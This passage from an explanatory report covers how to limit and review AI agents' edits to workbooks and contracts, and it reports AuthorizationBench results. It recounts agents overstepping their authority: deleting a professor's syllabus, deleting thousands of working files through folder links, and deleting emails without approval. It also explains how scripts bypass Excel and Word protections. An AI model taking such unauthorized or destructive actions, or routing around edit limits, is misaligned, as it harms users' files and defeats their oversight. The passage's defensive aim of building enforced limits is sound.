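| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Participants understood the agent's work better with Pista. When they explained what the agent had done and why, they mentioned significantly more steps, reasons and formulas. They also wrote shorter prompts, because they could correct one step without describing the whole task again. (A second figure for Pista, 2.19 prompts, probably leaves out these corrections.)

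The evidence that participants caught more errors is much weaker. They detected about one more issue for every three sessions, and the count includes issues that the tool itself pointed out. Sabouri and colleagues don't report the difference as statistically significant. Participants also completed hardly any more of the task.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in the agent's decisions, and that better review of the finished file is not enough. Their experiment can't establish this, because the baseline provided only a summary and nobody in the study had a filtered list of differences like the one for the sales plan. A fair test would give one group Pista and another the finished workbook with such a list, then count the planted errors each group found.

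Watching the steps can also make people less careful. One participant "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking because they trusted Pista more. That could be a particular problem for unrequested changes, since the panel shows only the formulas and cells that belong to a step. If saving the file removes a shape or unhides a sheet, there may be no step to inspect. Only six of the 16 participants used the feature that displays formulas and ranges, although it is the closest thing in Pista to a diff.

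### What a diff leaves to the reader

A diff can't separate wanted changes from unwanted ones without a statement of scope. For the sales plan, the user can write one in a line: the value in Assumptions!B7, any text that quotes the growth rate, and whatever recalculates. A request to find and fix the errors in a model, like the 100 debugging tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, is much harder to translate into a list of cells. The instructions for those tasks don't identify the wrong cells, so step 3 has no requested changes to remove, and somebody has to judge each correction.

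A diff also cannot show an update that the agent failed to make, such as a note in Forecast!A1 that still reads 4.0%. Searching the new workbook for the old value would find that note, but it would also find the record of last year's plan in Assumptions!D7, which should stay at 4.0%, and it would miss a comment that growth will be "about four per cent".

Length is the most practical difficulty. Tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* require changes to 593.5 cells on average. At five seconds per cell, a reviewer would need about 50 minutes to read the correct changes alone. The average varies a great deal by type of task:

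| Type of task | Tasks | Average cells that must change |
|---|---|---|
| Financial modelling | 100 | 1,164.5 |
| Debugging | 100 | 656.6 |
| Charts and pivot tables | 24 | 88.3 |
| Filling in a template | 97 | 65.7 |

These are large jobs rather than narrow edits. The count also includes every cell whose value or formula has to change, so presumably many of those cells only recalculate. Correcting one input that feeds 300 formulas could add 301 cells to the total, and step 4 would reduce those 301 to one. It is unknown how much shorter the average list would become.

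Grouping the remaining changes can shorten the list further. Sabouri and colleagues propose a *semantic diff*, which shows the operation that produced a set of changes instead of every cell it affected. If an agent fills 500 cells with the same lookup formula, the user reads one formula and its explanation.

Excel's R1C1 notation makes such grouping easy because a formula refers to other cells by their distance from its own cell. A formula in D2 that multiplies B2 by C2 and one in D3 that multiplies B3 by C3 are both written =RC[-2]*RC[-1]. A program can list all the cells with identical formula text as one change.

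The program has to build these groups from the saved cells, not from the agent's description of the step. If the agent filled 499 rows with the formula and typed a number into row 212, it would still describe the step as one formula applied to the whole column. Grouping the saved cells would put row 212 on its own line.

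## Limiting what an agent may change

On November 4, 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, he found a message from Claude admitting that it had deleted the final version of his autumn 2026 syllabus and the main notes from a 2023 class. Claude had found one wrong page reference, between pages 484 and 485, but hadn't corrected it. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) and Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) describe the message in the most detail.

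Page numbers that high suggest that the notes cited a textbook and that Baude wanted the citations updated. The deleted notes may have been the ones Claude was supposed to edit, though this is unclear from the reports. Either way, Claude didn't make the requested edits, and it deleted at least one unrelated file, the syllabus.

It is unclear what access Claude had. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) says that neither the model nor the interface is public. Claude must at least have been able to delete files outside the task. *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (Tom's Hardware) quotes an apology that gives Claude's "own carelessness" as the cause, which doesn't explain what happened.

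Baude recovered everything from Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions of the files. Comparing the notes before and after the edit wouldn't have revealed that the syllabus was missing, because the syllabus was a separate file. A limit on which files Claude could delete would have prevented its deletion.

### Copies and backups

The simplest limit is to let the agent edit only a copy. The user can then undo any damage by going back to the original, but the agent can still change anything in the copy. If it rounds March's sales in a copy of the sales plan, the error enters the company's forecast as soon as the user replaces the original with that copy.

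The copy also has to be fully separate from the original. In September 2026, a developer reportedly told Claude Code, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the first ten tasks went well. For the eleventh, Claude Code had to rebuild a test copy containing 614 Windows folders that were actually pointers to the developer's working files. While clearing out the copy, it followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files, along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to delete. The story comes from a Reddit post that is no longer available, and Cross notes that nobody has independently verified it.

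A folder of contracts or workbooks can contain similar pointers, so copying only the file that needs editing is safer than copying the whole folder.

A backup helps only if the agent can't damage it too. The developer's project used Git, a program that keeps old versions of files, but the deletion also destroyed the stored versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files' contents. Cross also mentions a report of an agent that deleted a company's live data and its backups. Baude was luckier because Claude had no access to Dropbox's version history.

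Writing the edited copy back can also erase other people's changes. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent reads a paper, changes its title and writes the whole file back. If a co-author revised a section in the meantime, the agent overwrites that revision, even though it edited only the title.

*Orchestral AI* (2026), which presents a framework for building agents, describes a file-editing tool that stores a fingerprint of each file when the agent reads it. If the file has changed by the time the agent tries to edit it, the tool returns an error with an instruction to read the file again.

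### Read-only source files

The sales figures in the Actuals sheet presumably come from the company's accounts. An agent might need to read the accounts to find out whether June's 10,800 is an error, but it has no reason to change them. Making the accounts file read-only stops the agent from changing it, though the agent can still put a wrong number in the sales plan.

Marking a file as read-only is weak protection. An agent that runs under the user's account can usually remove the mark. On macOS and Linux, a folder's permissions normally determine who can delete the files in it, so the agent may be able to delete a file it can't edit.

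It is safer to give the agent a separate account that can read the relevant files but write to only one of them. Cross recommends enforcing such permissions in the file system or programming interface instead of relying on the prompt. Such permissions would have saved Baude's syllabus, but might not have saved the notes if they were the file Claude could edit and deletion was allowed.

File permissions are also too coarse for the sales plan. The growth rate and the sales figures are in the same workbook, so an agent that can change Assumptions!B7 can also change the March sales figure.

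### Locked cells and protected ranges

Excel can restrict editing to particular cells. It locks every cell by default, but the locks take effect only when somebody protects the sheet, as Microsoft's *Lock cells to protect them in Excel* explains. The user therefore unlocks the cells the agent may edit, here Assumptions!B7 and the note in Forecast!A1, and then protects all three sheets.

An agent working in Excel can now change the growth rate and the note, but Excel blocks it from entering a new figure for March or typing a constant over the formula in Forecast!B4. The forecast still recalculates, because the lock stops edits to the formula, not changes to its result. By default, Excel also blocks formatting changes on a protected sheet, so the agent couldn't remove the decimals from B7. The agent can still reveal a hidden sheet unless the workbook's structure is also protected, which is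 a separate setting.

Microsoft's *Protect a worksheet* warns that worksheet protection "isn't intended as a security feature" and only prevents users from modifying locked cells, whether by accident or on purpose. If no password is set, an agent working in Excel can turn the protection off.

A bigger gap is that locked cells give almost no protection against an agent that edits the file with a Python script. A lock is a setting stored in the file, and Excel enforces it. The openpyxl library doesn't, so a script can load the protected sales plan, change the March figure and save the workbook without any error. The sheet would still be protected when the user opened it, which could make the change harder to suspect.

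Google Sheets can similarly protect a whole sheet except for certain cells, as Mount Marty University's *Protect a Range or Sheet in Google Sheets* describes. In the sales plan, a user could protect all of Actuals, all of Assumptions except B7, and all of Forecast except A1.

Google ties the permissions to people's accounts, which is the main difference from Excel. According to Cedarville University's *Use Protected Ranges in Google Sheets*, only the owner can edit a protected range by default, and the owner can choose who else may. An agent working under the owner's account would therefore face no restriction. The agent needs its own account, which the owner leaves off the list of editors for the protected ranges. According to Google's scripting reference, permission to edit the spreadsheet is separate from permission to edit a protected sheet, so the owner has to set both.

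Google enforces these permissions on its own servers, so a script running under the agent's account should be blocked just as a person typing in the browser would be. Google's *Protect, hide, and edit sheets* says that people shouldn't use protection as a security measure, because others can still copy or export the spreadsheet. This matters more for secrecy than for unrequested changes, because an agent that edits an exported copy leaves the original unchanged.

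Protected ranges also can't lock a cell's formatting while letting people edit its value, according to Google's *Protect a sheet or range*. An agent allowed to change the growth rate could therefore make 4.5% appear as 5%. Excel's default protection prevents this. Protected ranges don't work on a workbook in Microsoft's format either, so the user would first have to convert the sales plan and then check that the conversion hadn't changed anything.

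### Restrictions in Word

Word's Restrict Editing command can make a contract read-only apart from selected passages. If the user exempts only clause 7.2, which sets the payment period, an agent working in Word can change that period but can't edit "thirty (30) days" in the termination clause. The same command can allow only comments or only tracked changes. With tracked changes, an agent can still make an unrequested edit, but Word marks it for the user to accept or reject.

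An agent limited to editing one paragraph can still do serious damage. In OfficeEditBench, WorkBuddy dropped an invoice condition from the passage it had to change, so this limit would not have prevented the error.

Users can set a finer limit with a content control, a marked region in a Word document such as a box for a date or a name. If a user puts only "30 days" in a content control and restricts the document to filling in forms, an agent working in Word can change the payment period but can't remove a condition from the rest of the sentence. Setting this up takes longer than changing the clause by hand, so it makes most sense for standard contracts that a company edits often.

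As in Excel, these restrictions depend on the program that opens the file. A script using python-docx can edit the protected text.

### Tools that accept only permitted places

A limit that also stops scripts has to take away the agent's general permission to write to the file. The agent gets an editing tool instead, and a program that it can't alter decides which edits the tool accepts. For the sales plan, this could work as follows:

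1. The user permits a new value in Assumptions!B7 and new text in Forecast!A1. The program stores this list with a fingerprint of the workbook.
2. The agent reads whatever it needs, but it can change the workbook only by sending the tool a cell address and the new content.
3. The program compares each request with the list, including whether the agent wants to change a value, a formula or a format.
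4. The tool makes the permitted changes. It refuses any others, tells the agent why and logs the attempt.

A tool for contracts could accept a paragraph number and replacement text in the same way.

Positions can shift during an edit, though. If the agent could also insert rows, a new row above the growth rate would leave the permission for B7 attached to the wrong cell. Named ranges avoid this because they move with their cells. Paragraph numbers can shift too, so a tool could tie them to one version of the document, as Chen and colleagues do with the editing limits in *RevGuard*.

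The tool must also be the agent's only way to change the file. If the agent can run Python on the same workbook, it can bypass the list. The list restricts only the edits the agent requests, so it can't prevent losses caused by the library that saves the file.

Someone still has to list what the agent may change, which is easy for a growth rate and much harder for a manuscript. *RevGuard* automates part of this. One language model proposes a limit based on the request, and a second model, with a separate prompt, checks whether the limit fits. A conventional program then turns the proposal into the final rules. If both models miss a passage that depends on the target, the rules will be too narrow.

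*PatchWrite* (2026) reports the closest published test of such a tool, covering 192 repair jobs on 24 short scientific manuscripts. The tool lets a model replace only a fixed range of lines in a paper's source text. It accepts the edit only if the paper still compiles into a PDF and passes a check on its evidence.

A Qwen model at first failed to produce an acceptable edit in a quarter of the jobs because it deleted lines by leaving them empty. Instructing it to turn those lines into hidden comments eliminated these failures. The share of accepted edits that fully repaired the fault then fell from 93.75% to 84.9%, but more edits were accepted. If the initial failure rate is based on all 192 jobs, the number of full repairs rose from 135 to 163.

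Readers also compared 16 pairs of PDFs and, where the facts had to stay the same, always preferred the version with the limited edit. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the limited edits were prepared answers rather than the model's own work.

No published test seems to compare a limited tool with an unrestricted one on Word or Excel files. OfficeEditBench's Medium tasks would suit such a test well. They could show how much the limits improve preservation and how many required changes they block.

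### What a refused write reveals

A tool that logs its refusals shows what the agent tried to do, even though the file is undamaged. The following table applies two different limits to an agent that attempts the same edits to the sales plan as in the earlier comparison of files:

| Attempted change | Limit: value of B7 | Limit: value of B7 and text of Forecast!A1 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate raised to 4.5% | Accepted | Accepted |
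| Note updated to 4.5% | Refused | Accepted |
| March's sales rounded | Refused | Refused |
| Monthly average typed over its formula | Refused | Refused |
| Growth rate shown without decimals | Refused | Refused |

With the wider limit, the finished workbook contains exactly the changes it should, so a user who compared it with the original would find nothing wrong. Only the log would show that the agent had tried to round March's sales. A user who saw this in the log might check the agent's other work more carefully.

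The narrower limit also blocks the update to the note, which the request required. The log lists this refusal along with the others, so the number of refusals doesn't measure how often the agent tried to over-edit. Somebody has to decide which blocked changes the request required.

Limits on what an agent may change are more likely to block needed corrections in prose. If an agent editing the manuscript in EditPropBench could change only sentences containing "215", it could not correct the phrase "a few hundred items".

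The error message partly determines what the agent does after a refusal. The messages in *Orchestral AI* include the name of the error, the reason for it and instructions for what to do next. For the note, a useful message would identify Forecast!A1 as outside the permitted cells and include instructions for requesting access. After a bare "access denied", the agent might look for another way to write to the file, or finish without mentioning the note.

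### Instructions compared with enforced limits

Telling an agent to change only cell B7 takes a few seconds and reduces unnecessary edits, but doesn't eliminate them. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), language models had to improve an abstract by editing only the word, phrase, sentence or longer passage that a person had edited. They often changed other sentences as well.

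Explicitly telling the models to keep to the same scope helped, but they still revised whole sentences or longer passages significantly more often than people did. On the weakest abstracts, this instruction also led to scores 4.6% lower on average than a prompt based on a scoring rubric did. Some of these abstracts probably needed broader changes than the person had made.

An agent can also lose an instruction during a long task. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an agent that started deleting emails after Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked it to suggest which to delete and wait for approval. The agent had apparently lost the instruction when it condensed a large inbox to fit its working memory. A permission to read emails but not delete them would have stayed in force.

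The most systematic evidence on such behaviour comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. It tested whether agents stay within the authority that a user's instruction gives them. By design, its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has no access controls to stop an agent from exceeding that authority.

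It starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its authority. The researchers turned each case into a task, then created variations by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286 tasks. Each task specifies the instruction, what counts as completing it and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. In one task, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but may not post there under the user's name.

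The researchers tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one combination with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs, and a person who reviewed 100 of them agreed in 97 with its verdict on whether the agent had exceeded its authority.

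More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents exceeded their authority at a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. They completed 92.2% of the runs, but overstepped in 19.1% of those. In another 1.5% of all runs, they exceeded their authority without completing the task, much as Claude did with Baude's files.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under harmless pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the task contained malicious instructions from a third party (17.6%). One harmless pressure is a noticeable item just outside the task, such as a suspicious sales figure for June when the user has asked only for a new growth rate. Another is a permitted method that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. An agent with both a slow editing tool and unrestricted Python would face this second pressure.

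The tasks include 38 office tasks and 24 legal ones, categories that cover reports, contracts and filings, and agents write files in some tasks. But many of the forbidden actions involve sending, posting or reading something, and Zhang and colleagues report no separate rate for document edits, so the 19.2% can't be used as a rate of unrequested changes.

The study's rate may not be a good estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday use. The tasks recreate situations known to tempt agents, which probably raises the rate. But the judge looked only for the actions listed for each task, so it would have missed other kinds of overstepping. The study is more useful as evidence that current models can't be relied on to limit themselves when nothing else stops them.

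Enforced limits can't entirely replace instructions. A list of permitted cells or paragraphs limits where the agent may write, but doesn't specify which meaning it must keep. If a user wants all of clause 7.2 reworded, the agent needs permission to change every word, so the user can preserve the invoice condition only by instructing the agent to keep it.

### Asking for a wider scope

When a limit blocks a change the request requires, the agent needs a way to ask for more access. For the sales plan, it could send the user the cell address (Forecast!A1), the current note and the proposed note, and explain that the current note quotes the old growth rate. If the user agrees, the program adds the cell to the list and the agent tries again.

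The same procedure applies to suspected errors. An agent has to ask before changing June's sales figure, so the user learns that the figure may be wrong and can check the accounts.

The approval has to come from outside the agent. If the agent could edit the list of permitted cells, it could add June's cells itself. Chen and colleagues warn that a proposed edit can weaken the rule meant to restrict it, so the rules should be stored where the agent can't write.

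A user could also ask for a complete list of proposed changes at the start and approve it once. This reduces interruptions, but the list may miss necessary changes that are hard to find. In EditPropBench, Claude Opus 4.7 updated fewer of the hard sentences when it planned its edits first. The agent should therefore be able to ask for more access after it starts.

In AuthorizationBench, agents contacted the user before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and type of work. This doesn't prove that contacting the user prevented the overstepping, since agents may do so more often in tasks where the boundary is easier to notice.

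The user in these runs was also unusually dependable, because it was a language model instructed to refuse every forbidden action the agent proposed. A real person who has approved a dozen sensible requests might approve the next one without reading it. Grouping requests would help, for example by using a single request to cover all the notes that quote the growth rate.

Agents also often asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both exceeded its authority and contacted the user, it asked nothing until after it had first overstepped. With an enforced limit, a write beyond the agent's authority would fail until the user approved it.
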